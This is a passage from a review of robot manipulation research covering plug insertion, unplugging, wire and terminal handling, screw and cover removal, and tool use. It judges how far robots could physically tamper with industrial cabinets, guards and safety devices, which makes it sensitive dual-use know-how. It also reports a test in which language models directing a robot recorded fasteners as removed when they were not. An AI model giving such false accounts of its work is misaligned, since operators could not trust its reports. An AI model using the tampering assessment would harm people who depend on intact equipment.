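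The reward had to prevent the robot from pushing down too soon. The robot earned points for progress into the hole only when the rotation was nearly correct, and it earned more as the sideways error shrank. In simulation, the success rate stayed near zero with a conventional reward and the bottom of the hole as the target, but reached 98.2% with the new reward. The simulator varied friction and arm stiffness and gave the policy slightly wrong hole positions so that the policy would learn to correct errors by feel.

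The researchers then ran the policy, without further training, on eight real tasks with unfamiliar objects: a USB plug, two-pin and three-pin mains plugs, a DC power plug, three connectors from electric-car battery circuits and a pair of gears. It succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts, including 59 of 60 with the car-battery connectors. This is unusually strong evidence for searching and aligning at the fourth level, unfamiliar equipment.

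However, the plug was already in the gripper at the start, and a person had guided the arm by hand beforehand to record the socket's position. The gripper also had to point straight down at all times, which suits sockets on a table. The tests don't show how well the method would work on a port that faces sideways, such as one on the front of a cabinet.

Force sensing was especially helpful when the recorded position was wrong. Ma and colleagues used a real hexagonal hole with 0.02 mm of clearance and shifted its reported position by up to 3 mm. The policy with force sensing succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, and one without it succeeded in 31. When the error was 2–3 mm, they succeeded in 11 and 7 of 15 attempts, respectively. The policy with force sensing can therefore correct a small error in a known position, which is a much easier task than finding a socket whose position is unknown.

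Kowalski and colleagues also found that using a camera can make a policy transfer less well to new tasks. They trained a camera-based policy on three parts, including an Ethernet plug, and used it to teach a second policy that had only position, speed and force readings. The camera-based policy failed all ten attempts at each of eight unfamiliar tasks with a standard assembly board, apparently because it had learned what its training station looked like. The policy without cameras succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with both Ethernet and USB, and in 5 of 10 with D-SUB, a wide plug with many pins. Half an hour of further training, which included training a new camera-based teacher, raised the D-SUB score to 10 of 10. The Ethernet task was only partly unfamiliar, because the plug had also appeared in training and only the socket was different.

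VE2VF's second policy could work without a camera because a person had already guided the arm to each socket to record its position. The policy had also learned from a teacher with vision. In SHaRe-RL, the success rate fell to 10% without a camera, but Stranghöner and colleagues had shifted the starting position by 2 cm and trained the version without vision from scratch. Someone planning to tamper with a connector could record its socket's position in a few minutes, as was done for VE2VF. A robot sent alone to an unfamiliar cabinet would need vision to locate the socket, and Kowalski's camera-based policy failed on appearance.

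### Unplugging, latches and locking collars

Elhadad, Kiyokawa and Harada (2026) point out in *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that an inserted part ends up constrained on all sides, whereas a part being removed can always move in some direction. This makes removal easier than insertion in one respect, because a robot can feel for the direction of least resistance and follow it. Their policy learned to do this in simulation with a simple peg, while a separate estimator tracked the most likely release direction. On real hardware, it succeeded in 100% of attempts with two peg-and-hole pairs, 90% with a propeller inside an air-conditioning unit and 75% with the unit's hooked front cover. A person chose where the robot gripped, and none of the parts was an electrical connector.

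A latched plug is harder to remove because pulling alone won't release it. The plastic tab on an Ethernet plug has to stay pressed while the plug comes out, so a two-fingered gripper must press the tab without losing its hold on the plug. Many industrial sensor cables have a round connector with a locking collar that has to be turned first. A threaded collar may take several turns, and the robot has to regrip it whenever its wrist reaches the end of its range. The air-conditioning cover, whose hooks and lips also release in sequence, is the closest comparison, and it had the lowest success rate of the four tasks.

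There is little evidence on whether robots can unplug real connectors, and much of it describes tests or training data rather than measured success. *REASSEMBLE* (2025), a collection of recordings for training robots, includes the removal of Ethernet and USB plugs from a standard board. These recordings show what the arm can do under human control, which is the first level of evidence. The collection leaves out the board's three threaded nuts because of limits in the robot and teleoperation set-up, which suggests that locking collars may also be difficult. The *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) defines tasks in which a robot unplugs a network cable and plugs it in again.

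*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's general robot model, includes tasks in which the robot removes a network cable or a power plug from a computer. The robot scores 1.0 for removal and 0.6 if it grasps the cable and tries to pull it out but fails. These scores are not success rates, because a robot could average 0.6 without unplugging anything.

Research on taking electronics apart does not fill the gap. The learned systems described in *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a review of that field, pry out batteries or separate sheets of material. *PACER* (2026) is more relevant because it tests a VLA for dismantling computer motherboards, and one of its five targets is a connector block. Each method had 20 attempts per component, but scoring stopped before the robot carried out the removal. The test therefore measures whether the robot moves to the right place, which is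 useful for tampering, but not whether it can pull the connector out.

Insertion studies may also include some unplugging that isn't scored. So that it could practise without human help, the SHaRe-RL robot made a scripted movement back to its starting position after each attempt, which presumably pulled the module out. It had never let go of the module, so it didn't have to find or grip anything. Pulling is probably most of the physical work of removing a plug without a latch, and it is reasonable to expect that a robot able to insert such a plug could also remove it. This doesn't extend to connectors with latches or collars, which require additional movements.

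### Which parts robots have demonstrated

| Part of the job | Best evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the socket | Scripted movement, or a position that a person recorded by hand | 2 |
| Search and alignment, practised connector | 90 of 90 for a car-door connector, 20 of 20 for a Harting module | 3 |
| Search and alignment, unfamiliar connector | 152 of 160 over eight tasks, with the part already held and the socket located | 4, for this part only |
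| Seating and snapping in | Harting module, with scripted actions after contact | 2–3 |
| Checking the connection | Depth, a classifier or a human observer, without an electrical test | 3 at most |
| Pulling out an unlatched plug | Teleoperated recordings and probably scripted withdrawal | 1–2 |
| Releasing a latch or collar | Indirect, from hooked covers | Not established for connectors |

The strongest results are for insertion, which engineers used to consider the hardest phase. A robot can insert a plug by touch, even into an unfamiliar socket, once somebody has put the plug in its gripper and recorded the socket's position. This makes a planned connection physically plausible, especially if a person prepares the robot on site or controls it remotely. If the socket is occupied, however, the robot first has to remove the existing plug, which on industrial equipment often has a latch or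 a collar.

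## Handling loose wires, terminals and cables

A plug gives the robot a rigid part to hold, but many wires in an electrical cabinet have no plug. An electrician strips the insulation from the end of each wire and fastens the bare copper in a terminal, a small metal clamp inside a plastic housing. Bridging a circuit or disconnecting a single conductor often means handling these wires. The copper tip is typically a millimetre or two across, and the terminal's opening is only slightly wider.

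### Why a wire is harder to place than a plug

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid plug, and a robot that holds the plug firmly controls all six. A wire can bend and twist at every point along its length, so a few numbers can't describe its shape. *ImaginationPolicy* (Lu, Gao and Jia, 2025) explains that a robot controls only the part of a flexible object that its gripper is holding. The rest moves according to its stiffness, its weight and whatever it touches. *WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that part of a wire can also block the camera's view of another part, and that differences in stiffness make a wire's movement hard to predict.

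The free end of a wire behaves roughly like a beam clamped at one end. A sideways force F moves the tip by FL³/(3EI), where L is the length that sticks out of the gripper, E is the stiffness of the metal and I depends on the wire's thickness. Because L is cubed, doubling the free length makes the tip move eight times as far. A sideways force of 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams, moves the tip of a solid copper wire with a cross-section of 1 mm² by about 0.06 mm if 20 mm of wire sticks out, and by about 0.5 mm if 40 mm does. Stranded wire of the same size bends much more easily. Gripping the wire close to its tip reduces this bending, but the robot's fingers may then hit the terminal's housing before the copper is far enough in.

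Pushing harder along the wire makes it buckle. Soft copper also stays bent after a firm knock, so the tip may point in a new direction after a failed attempt, and the wire can roll between the fingers as the gripper closes. The robot therefore has to find the tip again after every grasp, and often after every miss, whereas once it has located the tip of a moulded plug in its grip, it can rely on that position until the plug slips.

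### Finding and steering a wire

Robots can avoid much of this difficulty by tracking only the part of the wire that matters, or by pulling the wire straight. Zhu and colleagues' scripted program for pressing a simulated wire into a clip does both. It grips the wire at the point nearest the clip, turns the gripper to match the wire's direction, and pulls the wire past the clip until it is taut. It then eases the tension and pushes the wire down into the slot. The program needs to know little about the wire's shape because a taut wire is nearly straight.

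This approach still depends on whether the far end of the wire is fixed. In the simulation the far end is loose, and tension drags it across the table. The program therefore has to set the pulling direction once, when it grasps the wire, because a direction calculated from the moving end would shift the target at every step. In a cabinet, the far end is usually fixed in another terminal, which makes the wire easier to pull straight, but pulling too hard can loosen that second connection.

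Lu and colleagues use a learned policy to choose the grasp and the final position together, since where the robot grips a rope determines which part of it the robot can steer. The policy works from a camera with a depth sensor on the robot's wrist, and a conventional motion planner moves the arm. In their test, the robot picked up a rope from a table and pressed it into a clamp, with both placed in random positions. It succeeded in 87 of 100 attempts across six kinds of rope, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 80%.

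The paper calls the task cable insertion, but the robot handled a rope rather than an electrical wire. The open clamp could take the rope at any point along its length, so the robot never had to aim a tip. The positions the policy predicted for this task were off by 8.1 mm and 6.5 degrees, which the clamp evidently tolerated. At a row of terminals, an 8 mm error would often put the wire in front of a neighbouring terminal. The result is good evidence that a robot can pick up a flexible object and lay it in a fitting on an open table, but weak evidence that it can do wiring.

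### Reaching a socket and seating the plug

A plug on the end of a loose cable combines both problems. The plug is rigid, but the cable sags and pulls it out of line as the robot moves. WireCraft simulates this task and scores reaching the socket and inserting the plug separately. The robot reaches the socket if it brings the plug within 2 cm, and completes the insertion only if it seats the tip. The clearance is 3 mm, roughly ten times that of the Harting modules described earlier.

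Zhu and colleagues first trained an RL policy that received the exact positions of the plug and the socket, which a real robot would have to estimate. They then trained another that used camera images instead. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Shape of plug | Seated, exact positions | Reached socket, camera images | Seated, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 94% | 68% | 41% |
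| Cuboid | 95% | 42% | 6% |
| Ethernet-style | 96% | 52% | 18% |
| DisplayPort | 93% | 34% | 3% |

The first column shows that the simulated arm can do the task when it has perfect information. With camera images, the policy often failed to reach the socket. When it came within 2 cm, it seated the Ethernet-style plug in about a third of attempts and the DisplayPort plug in about a tenth. It did best with the cylinder, which fits at any rotation. This suggests that the policy had trouble seeing how the plug was turned, and Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

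The general-purpose VLA π0.5 reached the Ethernet-style socket in 6.2% of attempts and never seated the plug. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to brief fine-tuning, during which they left the model's vision network unchanged. The score is therefore weak evidence of the best a VLA can do, and the newer π0.6 was reliable in the real Ethernet task described earlier.

Camera-based policies also struggled to handle the wire directly. Given exact positions, the RL policy pressed a wire into a single clip in 95% of attempts and laid it along a straight channel in 82%. ACT, an imitation-learning method that works from images, succeeded in 64% and 19% of attempts, respectively.

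ACT did better on a real arm than one might expect from these numbers, though the test was easier. The socket stayed in one place and the plug started within a 3 by 3 cm area. After training on real demonstrations alone, the robot seated the plug in 3 of 20 attempts. When Zhu and colleagues added two kinds of simulated data, it succeeded in 16 of 20, which supports a lower bound of about 60% on the success rate. The mixture also contained more data in total, so the improvement may come from quantity as much as variety. Policies trained only in simulation did poorly on the real arm.

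Much of the improvement seems to have come from better grasping. With one data mixture, the robot brought the plug to the socket in 95% of attempts but seated it in only 65%, because it sometimes held the plug at an angle that made insertion impossible. With the full mixture, it reached the socket in 85% of attempts and seated the plug in 80%. A robot that picks up a loose cable badly may therefore be unable to plug it in, even if it reaches the socket. None of these real attempts used the arm's force sensor, so it is unclear how many of the failures force sensing would have prevented.

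### Terminal assembly by sight and touch

In *Visuo-tactile feedback policies for terminal assembly facilitated by reinforcement learning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that touch made a very large difference when a robot took a terminal head from a tray and pressed it into its base. The head is a rigid plastic part with ten pins and three springy latches. It belongs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs many machines. The task involved no wires.

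The robot's fingertips contained small cameras that film a soft gel pad from behind. When the fingers close on an object, the pad deforms, and the image shows how the object is sitting in the grip. Li and colleagues divided the job into four steps:

1. A policy that works from ordinary cameras grasps the terminal head.
2. A second network estimates from the fingertip images how far the head has shifted or turned, and the arm corrects for it. The average error was about 0.1 mm and 0.3 degrees.
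3. A policy trained by RL combines the ordinary and fingertip images to guide the latches into their grooves.
4. A scripted push straight down seats the pins.

The robot succeeded from all 100 starting poses. When the policy for the third step had only the ordinary cameras, it succeeded once in 100 attempts, and with only the fingertip images it succeeded 23 times. The robot can use the ordinary cameras to bring the head close to the base, but the gripper blocks their view of the contact. The fingertip images show the contact in detail but give no information about the base until the parts touch.

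The paper also compares the method with imitation learning, which succeeded in 9 of 100 attempts, and with an online RL algorithm, which never succeeded. The second result should not count against RL in general, because the successful policy also learned by RL on the robot. That policy started from 30 demonstrations, and a person stepped in when something went wrong. The online RL algorithm had no demonstrations and kept knocking the head against the base, which made the head slip in the grip or damaged the pins and the gel. Without the human data, Li and colleagues' algorithm fell to 32 successes. Training took 55 minutes, plus five hours collecting fingertip images.

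The perfect score may include runs that a person finished. Li and colleagues say that in both training and testing, an experimenter could take over with a joystick and complete the assembly if a grasp failed or the parts collided. They don't report how many of the 100 test runs needed this. If none did, the result supports a lower bound of 97% on the success rate at the third level of evidence; otherwise, the robot's unaided success rate was below 100%.

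On an installed controller, a removable terminal head usually has wires attached, so pressing it in or pulling it off changes up to ten connections in one movement. This is much easier for a robot than handling the wires individually. However, Li and colleagues' robot only pressed heads in. During training, a person pulled the head off by hand after every success, and automatic removal is left to future work. The weight and springiness of attached wires would also disturb both insertion and removal.

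### Mounting terminals on a cabinet rail

In *Simulation-Based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills*, Lämmle, Bálint and colleagues (2026) automated an earlier stage of building a cabinet. Their robot snapped terminal blocks onto a DIN rail, the standard metal strip that holds the components. Each block has a fixed hook on one side and a flexible hook on the other. The arm lowers the block until it touches the rail, slides it until the fixed hook catches, then tilts it until the flexible hook snaps over the opposite edge. The arm can then turn the block further to straighten it.

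Engineers scripted the form of these movements, and RL was used to set their speeds, forces and angles. The policy received position and force readings but no camera images. Training took place entirely in simulation, because snap hooks are hard to undo and someone would have had to reset a real robot's setup for each attempt. Ordinary robot simulators treat objects as rigid, so Lämmle and colleagues added a model of the hook based on the same bending formula that describes a free wire end. The model's first estimates of the sideways force were about twice the measured values, so they halved the formula's result.

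The policies then ran on a real arm without further training. Over 1,034 assembly attempts, the researchers shifted the rail by up to 5 mm and rotated it by up to 8 degrees. The policies achieved success rates of up to 100% over most of this range and became unreliable only at the largest rotations. Most of the other problems came from blocks that had slipped in the gripper. The paper does not give the total number of successes. The robot tried each combination of settings only about twice, so a perfect score at any one setting is weak evidence, but the pattern across hundreds of runs is convincing.

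One of the three experiments used a type of block that was absent from training. This is modest evidence at the fourth level, unfamiliar equipment, because the new block came from the same manufacturer and worked in the same way. The robot also knew roughly where the rail was. An error of 5 mm is large for a factory, but a robot that has just opened an unknown cabinet would face larger errors.

Lämmle and colleagues' robot mounted empty terminal blocks and never touched a wire. The experiment is relevant to tampering mainly because it shows that a robot can find a metal edge by touch and snap small electrical parts into place with controlled force. It provides little evidence about whether the robot could remove a block, because the hook that makes mounting easy also resists removal.

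### Inserting and soldering cables on a production line

Of these studies, the closest to real wiring is *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka. It describes a two-armed station that inserts three flexible power cables into the circuit board of an electric motor and solders them in place. The clearance between the cable tip and its hole is 0.3–0.6 mm, about as far as a light touch can bend the copper wire in the earlier example. Skilled workers previously did this job by hand.

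A worker loads the motors and puts the cables in a holder, and the station then runs by itself. Most of its movements are scripted. It uses learned policies only to grasp the motor, insert the cable and position the soldering iron. For insertion, a small network first finds the holes in images from two fixed cameras. The policy then receives the target hole's coordinates, the gripper's position and a small cut-out of each image around the hole. It can move the gripper in three directions but can't turn it. The system never reconstructs the cable's full shape, because only the tip's position relative to the hole matters at this stage.

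The cut-out images are too coarse to show when a cable has caught on the rim, so a force sensor under the motor detects it instead. The robot then backs off by a random distance of 2.5–4 mm and tries again.

The station ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes on a working production line and finished 108 motors. It succeeded on 322 of the 324 cables. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Staff hung a 2.5-kilogram weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measured the electrical resistance between them. The plug studies had no such electrical test, so these results are considerably better evidence of a working connection. If the attempts were independent, the results support a lower bound of about 98% on the success rate, but only for these cables at this station.

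The policy also estimates whether an insertion is complete, and both failures happened because it estimated this too early. The cable was only partly inserted and came out during later handling. A worker found the fault during inspection and fixed it in about 47 seconds. A factory can tolerate a few such errors because someone checks the product. A robot that made the same error while bridging a circuit might leave a connection that works at first but fails once the machine vibrates.

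Kim and colleagues also tested alternatives, with 150 attempts per method at each task. Depth cameras gave noisy readings of thin, shiny parts. A conventional system that located the cable tip and the hole in colour images had trouble with reflections and blocked views. Plain imitation learning from whole images and a fine-tuned π0.5 both did worse than the conventional systems at insertion, whereas Kim and colleagues' own method succeeded in more than 99% of attempts at every task. All the learning methods had the same amount of data, under 20 minutes per task, so π0.5 might have done better with more. Reinforcement learning on the real station repeatedly damaged cable tips and soldering tips, and the company abandoned it. The whole system took more than a year to develop and integrate on site.

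In a smaller test of new targets, after ten demonstrations at one hole, the soldering policy that worked from cut-outs brought the iron closer to a different hole than the other policies did. The VLA kept to its trained behaviour even when the researchers changed the written instruction. Pointing the policy at a hole worked better in this test than describing the hole in words, and that difference would matter in a cabinet with rows of identical terminals.

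### From the production line to an installed panel

Rewiring a terminal in an installed panel takes more steps than filling a hole in a motor. The robot has to find the right wire among many, release it from its clamp and move it without disturbing the wires around it. A new wire has to be cut to length, stripped and often fitted with a metal sleeve over the strands. The robot then has to insert the end, close the clamp and tug the wire gently to check that it holds. Kim and colleagues' station inserts prepared cables into an open workpiece and joins them permanently. None of the five systems releases an existing wire, strips insulation or closes a terminal clamp.

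Some of these missing steps are harder than others. Factories have long used machines that cut and strip wire from a reel, and someone planning ahead could give the robot a wire with prepared ends. Releasing a wire is more difficult, because many terminals need a screwdriver to open the clamp while something else pulls the wire out. That may take two arms in a space where one barely fits. Working at a panel is also harder than working at Neuromeka's station, which has fixed cameras, a seat that holds the motor and a force sensor underneath. A robot at a cabinet would have to bring its own sensors and look past its own gripper.

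Human control would solve part of the problem, because a teleoperator could pick out the right wire and notice when it had slipped. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 initial demonstrations of cable insertion in just over 19 minutes, or about 6.4 seconds each, excluding resets between attempts. A person steered the arm with a hand-held controller, presumably with a good view of the work. This is evidence at the first level, teleoperation, that an ordinary arm with a two-fingered gripper is precise enough to put a flexible cable into a sub-millimetre gap. The remaining obstacles would be access and the lack of touch, since this kind of controller doesn't let the operator feel the wire catch.

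Robots that work on live overhead power lines are relevant to tampering because they grip or clamp real conductors, and a person can control them from a safe distance. But overhead conductors are thick, hang in the open and take large clamps. Success on them would show that a robot can work on energised equipment, which depends mostly on insulation, but it would not show whether the robot could fit a thin wire into a crowded cabinet.

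## Driving screws, removing covers and using tools

Plugs, wires and terminals usually sit behind a cover, and a fixed guard is essentially a large cover, so a lot of physical tampering starts with unscrewing something. The robot has to find the fasteners, seat a tool on each one, press and turn it, keep hold of the loose parts and support the panel as it comes free.

### The mechanics of removing a cover

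A robot has to detect screws almost perfectly, because one missed screw keeps the panel in place. Ishikura, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions*, calculate how accurate detection must be for the outdoor unit of an air conditioner, which has about 20 screws. A camera system that detects 95% of screws would find all 20 on only 36% of units. Finding them all on 90% of units would require detecting about 99.5% of screws. The same calculation applies to removing them.

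Longer tools are harder to seat. If the tip is 10 cm from the robot's grip, an error of one degree at the wrist moves the tip by 1.7 mm, which is enough to miss the recess of a small screw. Mechanical design can solve part of the problem. Ishikura and colleagues' driver has a spring-mounted bit surrounded by a cone that guides the screw head into line.

Loosening a screw usually takes the most torque at the start, when the screw breaks loose. The common cross-shaped recess has sloping walls, so torque pushes the bit out unless the robot presses down on it. A slipping bit also wears the recess away, which makes the next attempt harder. Hexagonal recesses and bolt heads need much less pressure. The arm also has to resist the tool's reaction torque. In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) mounted their powered wrench at right angles to the robot's last joint so that the wrist would not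 have to absorb that torque.

Loose screws are mostly a nuisance, though one that falls into a live cabinet could cause a short circuit and stop the machine. The panel is a bigger problem. If a robot holds a 10-kilogram panel, one metre wide, by one edge, the weight acts half a metre from the gripper and produces a torque of about 49 N·m. This can make the panel rotate in the grip even if the arm can easily lift 10 kilograms.

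One hand is therefore enough for the first three steps if the machine is heavy or firmly mounted. A small enclosure needs a clamp or a second hand to keep it from turning with the screw, and the last screw on a large panel also takes two hands. Only loosening a tight screw and lifting require high force, and a power tool can supply the torque for the screw.

### Driving a small screw and fastening a zip tie

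In Physical Intelligence's screwdriver task, a two-armed robot uses an electric screwdriver to drive an M3 screw (3 mm in thread diameter) into a threaded hole. The screwdriver supplies the torque, but the robot has to align the tip with the screw. Physical Intelligence says this alignment must be accurate to less than a millimetre, at about 10 cm from the grasp. Xu and colleagues add that the screw doesn't always stand upright. They also say the camera on the opposite arm's wrist has the best view of the contact, so the second arm is useful even though the robot needs only one hand to hold the tool.

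The RL-token method, which trains a small network to edit the VLA's movements, raised success on the screw-insertion phase from 20% to 65% after about five hours of practice. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but with 50 scored attempts, the lower bound on the true success rate is just over 50%.

The zip-tie task requires two hands throughout. The robot has to thread the flexible tail through a narrow slot in the tie's head with millimetre precision, using its wrist cameras to locate both. In tests of the threading alone, it started with both ends already in its grippers. Threading a zip tie is closer to handling a wire than to removing a cover, because removing a fastened tie normally means cutting it.

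Xu and colleagues report that training improved the success rate by 40% for the screwdriver task and 60% for the zip tie task when the company scored each from start to finish, including picking up the tool or tie. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, and the difference is large. A relative increase of 40% could be a rise from 20% to 28% or from 50% to 70%, for example.

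Training raised throughput on both tasks, but Physical Intelligence shows the results only as bar charts without printed values. The chart scales end at 20 successes per ten minutes for the screwdriver and 15 for the zip tie, so the trained robot completed at most one screw every 30 seconds and one zip tie every 40 seconds. That is slow for a factory but would be fast enough for a guard with a dozen screws.

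However, driving a screw in differs from taking one out. The hard part of driving is starting the thread without jamming it, and a new screw offers little resistance until it is tight. An installed screw is already in its thread, so the robot only has to find and engage the recess, but it meets the highest torque straight away. Paint or dirt may also fill the recess, rust may have seized the thread, and the head may already be damaged. The M3 result doesn't show how the robot would cope with any of these problems. The robot also practised on one kind of screw in one kind of hole, so the result is evidence at the third level (a learned policy on the station where it trained).

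### Unscrewing used appliances and batteries

Recycling provides much better evidence on removal, because the equipment is worn and a robot has to open it. Ishikura and colleagues, from Panasonic and the University of Osaka, tested their system on 120 used outdoor units from a recycling plant. The screws had cross-shaped recesses, and many were rusty or dirty. Two industrial arms removed the screws with a pneumatic impact driver, which loosens tight screws with rapid blows, and then took off the covers.

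The system completely opened 72 of the 120 units and failed on 20. The researchers excluded the other 28 because of severely seized screws, recesses full of mud or covered by spider webs, or bent and cracked covers. They report a completion rate of 78.3% for the 92 remaining units, but the rate for all 120 is 60%. The lower figure is more useful for assessing tampering, since nobody would sort the machines beforehand. However, the guards on an indoor machine are probably in better condition than the covers of an air conditioner that has spent years outside.

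The paper doesn't break down the 20 failures by cause. If screws caused all of them and each unit had 20 screws, the success rate per screw on the accepted units would be about 98.8%. The real rate is probably higher, because some failures must have involved the covers.

A unit took 193 seconds on average. Unscrewing accounted for about 80 seconds, or roughly four seconds per screw, and removing the covers took another 45. This speed comes from a purpose-built cell, in which a magnetic table holds the unit and one camera locates all the screws on a side in a single picture. To match the camera's measurements to the arm's movements, each robot first visited 2,736 points in the workspace, which took about 4.5 hours. Slower systems need less setup. Ishikura and colleagues describe an earlier system that took a close-up picture of every screw and measured force to check that the bit had engaged.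 It needed 30 to 55 seconds per screw and removed every screw within two attempts.

Only the screw detection uses learning. Engineers trained it on about 39,000 pictures of screws and 43,000 of other things, and on a test rig it found 3,064 of 3,070 screws with no false alarms. The system follows a fixed order of steps that relies on every unit having the same panel arrangement, but it can handle unit models and screw positions that nobody has programmed.

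Allen and colleagues measured how much worse a robot performs when nobody has recorded the fastener positions for it. Their robot, an arm hanging from a gantry, removed the fasteners from the top cover of a Hyundai Ioniq 5 battery, which is over two metres long and weighs about 450 kilograms. They tested three methods, each with 204 attempts and no retries. In the first, a person had guided the arm to every fastener beforehand. The second used positions from an initial camera scan, and the third also corrected the tool's position by camera just before contact.

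| Method | Fasteners removed | Time for the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Positions taught by hand | 97% | 24 minutes |
| Initial camera scan | 57% | 29 minutes |
| Scan plus correction near the screw | 83% | 36 minutes |
| Human worker | 100% | 17 minutes |

The glossy black cover interfered with the depth camera, causing poor distance estimates and duplicate detections. The robot sometimes went back to a screw it had already removed or tried to remove one that didn't exist. When the robot used taught positions, most failures came from looseness in the tool, but some looseness was essential. The robot pressed down with only 10 newtons, and the play in a 15-centimetre extension let the socket move in a small spiral until it dropped over the fastener. With a 6-centimetre extension, the success rate fell from 97% to 47%.

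Even at a 97% success rate per fastener, the robot would leave about two of the cover's 68 fasteners behind on average. If the errors are independent, it would have only a 13% chance of removing them all on the first pass. Retries would help if the robot can detect which fasteners are still in.

In a separate test, Allen and colleagues had language models direct the robot to remove the last five fasteners and record each one as removed. When the models had to find the right command in a list of 39 general functions, they failed in 13 of 30 trials. In 11 of those failures, the record listed all five fasteners as removed, although the robot had removed one at most. When the programmers supplied a single ready-made removal command, all 30 trials succeeded. A robot relying on a false record would pull at a cover that was still attached.

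The test did not include the battery cover. Allen and colleagues suggest that the software could ask a person to lift it off, and they leave full disassembly for future work.

### Opening a case with two arms

Complete disassembly is easier to test on small electronics because the parts weigh little. *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that takes hard drives apart. The robot did ten teardowns on each of three makes, and a full teardown took 21 to 22 minutes. Each drive has 24 screws in three groups, including seven that hold the lid. With only its first, coarse position estimate, the robot removed about three of the seven lid screws. With a tiny camera for the final alignment, it removed all seven but worked more slowly.

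*Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes apart small battery packs. It picks up a pack from a table, takes off the lid, tips out the block of 21 cells and extracts them one by one. It has no clamp, so one arm holds while the other pulls, and they swap roles as needed. The robot completed 8 of 10 packs in about six minutes each, which supports a lower bound of 49% on the success rate.

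The packs were non-functional mock-ups, and the robot did no unscrewing because it had only two-fingered grippers. Its one learned component proposed where to grasp, but a person still had to remove a thin bracket from each pack because the grippers couldn't hold it reliably. Friction holds the bracket in place, and a person can remove it in five to ten seconds. A cover that lies flush with its frame could cause the same problem, because the robot still needs an edge to grip after the last screw is out.

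### Tool use by multi-fingered hands

The unscrewing robots from the recycling studies have their drivers permanently attached. A robot that had to use whatever was lying near a machine would need to pick up tools made for people, and multi-fingered hands could help with this. According to *SimToolReal* (2026), most earlier learning methods covered only parts of the problem, such as grasping a tool or spinning an object. The paper trains a single policy in simulation to move an object through a series of positions. On a real robot, the policy then handles everyday tools without further training, following movements taken from videos of people.

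Robots still have difficulty holding on to tools. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) used the same objects and movements to test hammering, wiping, scooping and brushing. A policy trained by the standard method often needed several tries to lift the tool. It typically pinched the handle between one fingertip and the backs of two other fingers, where the tool tended to slip because there is little friction. The new method produced a firmer grasp and could turn the tool within the hand. None of the four tasks involves a fastener, and brushing still works when the brush is a few millimetres out of place.

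Turning a fastener with the fingers is the focus of Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*. They used a five-fingered hand on an ordinary arm, and trained it in three steps:

1. In simulation, the hand learned to rotate a simple shape on a hinge. The researchers left out the screw thread because it is hard to simulate.
2. On the real robot, a person steered the wrist and switched the learned finger movement on and off, while a computer recorded the joint positions and the forces on the fingertips.
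3. A new policy learned from these recordings to control the arm and the fingers together. It has no camera and works entirely by feel.

The robot fastened nuts of four shapes, in ten trials each. On average it completed 95% to 99% of the required turning, in 75 to 124 seconds. Versions without touch readings, without a memory of recent readings, or without either averaged between 30% and 100%, depending on the nut. These percentages measure progress, so they can be high even if some nuts never became fully tight. The researchers also trained the hand to turn screwdrivers, and the main difficulty was the handle slipping in the fingers.

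Screwdrivers of different thickness can also require separate training. *ReDex* (2026) tested a robot hand on screwdrivers with handles 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 cm across. All three used the same policy from simulation, but each needed its own correction policy, trained on ten successful human-assisted runs. Someone preparing a robot could collect ten runs without much work, but a robot that finds an unfamiliar screwdriver beside a machine won't have that training data.

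Strength is another limit. *Mana* (2026) reports a four-fingered hand that picks up pliers, tongs, syringes and clothespins from a flat surface and operates them with 3 to 7 newtons of force. Cutting a 1 mm² copper wire takes very roughly 170 newtons at the blades, or some 35 newtons at the handles with five-to-one leverage. The hand can therefore open and close pliers but couldn't cut the wire with them. A tool bolted to the arm is stronger and easier to control, so someone equipping a robot to remove screws would have little reason to give it fingers.

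### The task board and the smoke detector

One robot demonstration involves opening an actual safety device. *Lessons Learned From the euROBIN Manipulation Skill Versatility Challenge At IROS 2024* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition entry of the Design and Learning Research Group, a team from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. The robot had to operate an electronic board in a fixed order: press a button, set a slider, move a plug, open a small door and test the circuit behind it, wrap a cable, and press another button. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a similar board in a later contest as simulating typical work in industrial electronics cabinets.

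DLRG's robot finished in 28.2 seconds in the laboratory and, by the team's account, 37.2 seconds at the competition. A person takes 16.3 seconds, and earlier teams averaged 83.5. The team guided the arm through each subtask by hand, recorded the path and replayed it relative to the board, so almost none of this speed comes from learning. The only learned component is an object detector, trained on 1,000 labelled pictures, which finds the board at the start and reads the slider's display. The team also made fingertips with a groove for the cable.

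The software starts each step without checking whether the last one worked, so if the probe slips out of the gripper, the robot carries on without it. This approach worked because the board was rigidly mounted and its layout was known to the millimetre. At the competition, a lighter table shook when the arm moved at full speed, so the team had to slow the arm down.

The rules also required teams to reuse their skills on a different device, and DLRG chose to replace the battery in a smoke detector. The vision system located the battery in the camera image. The robot then pried it out with a movement adapted from opening the board's door, put a new one in and pressed it down like a button. The team had to redefine only a few positions. It rehearsed the job several times but kept only one representative trial, so there is no success rate.

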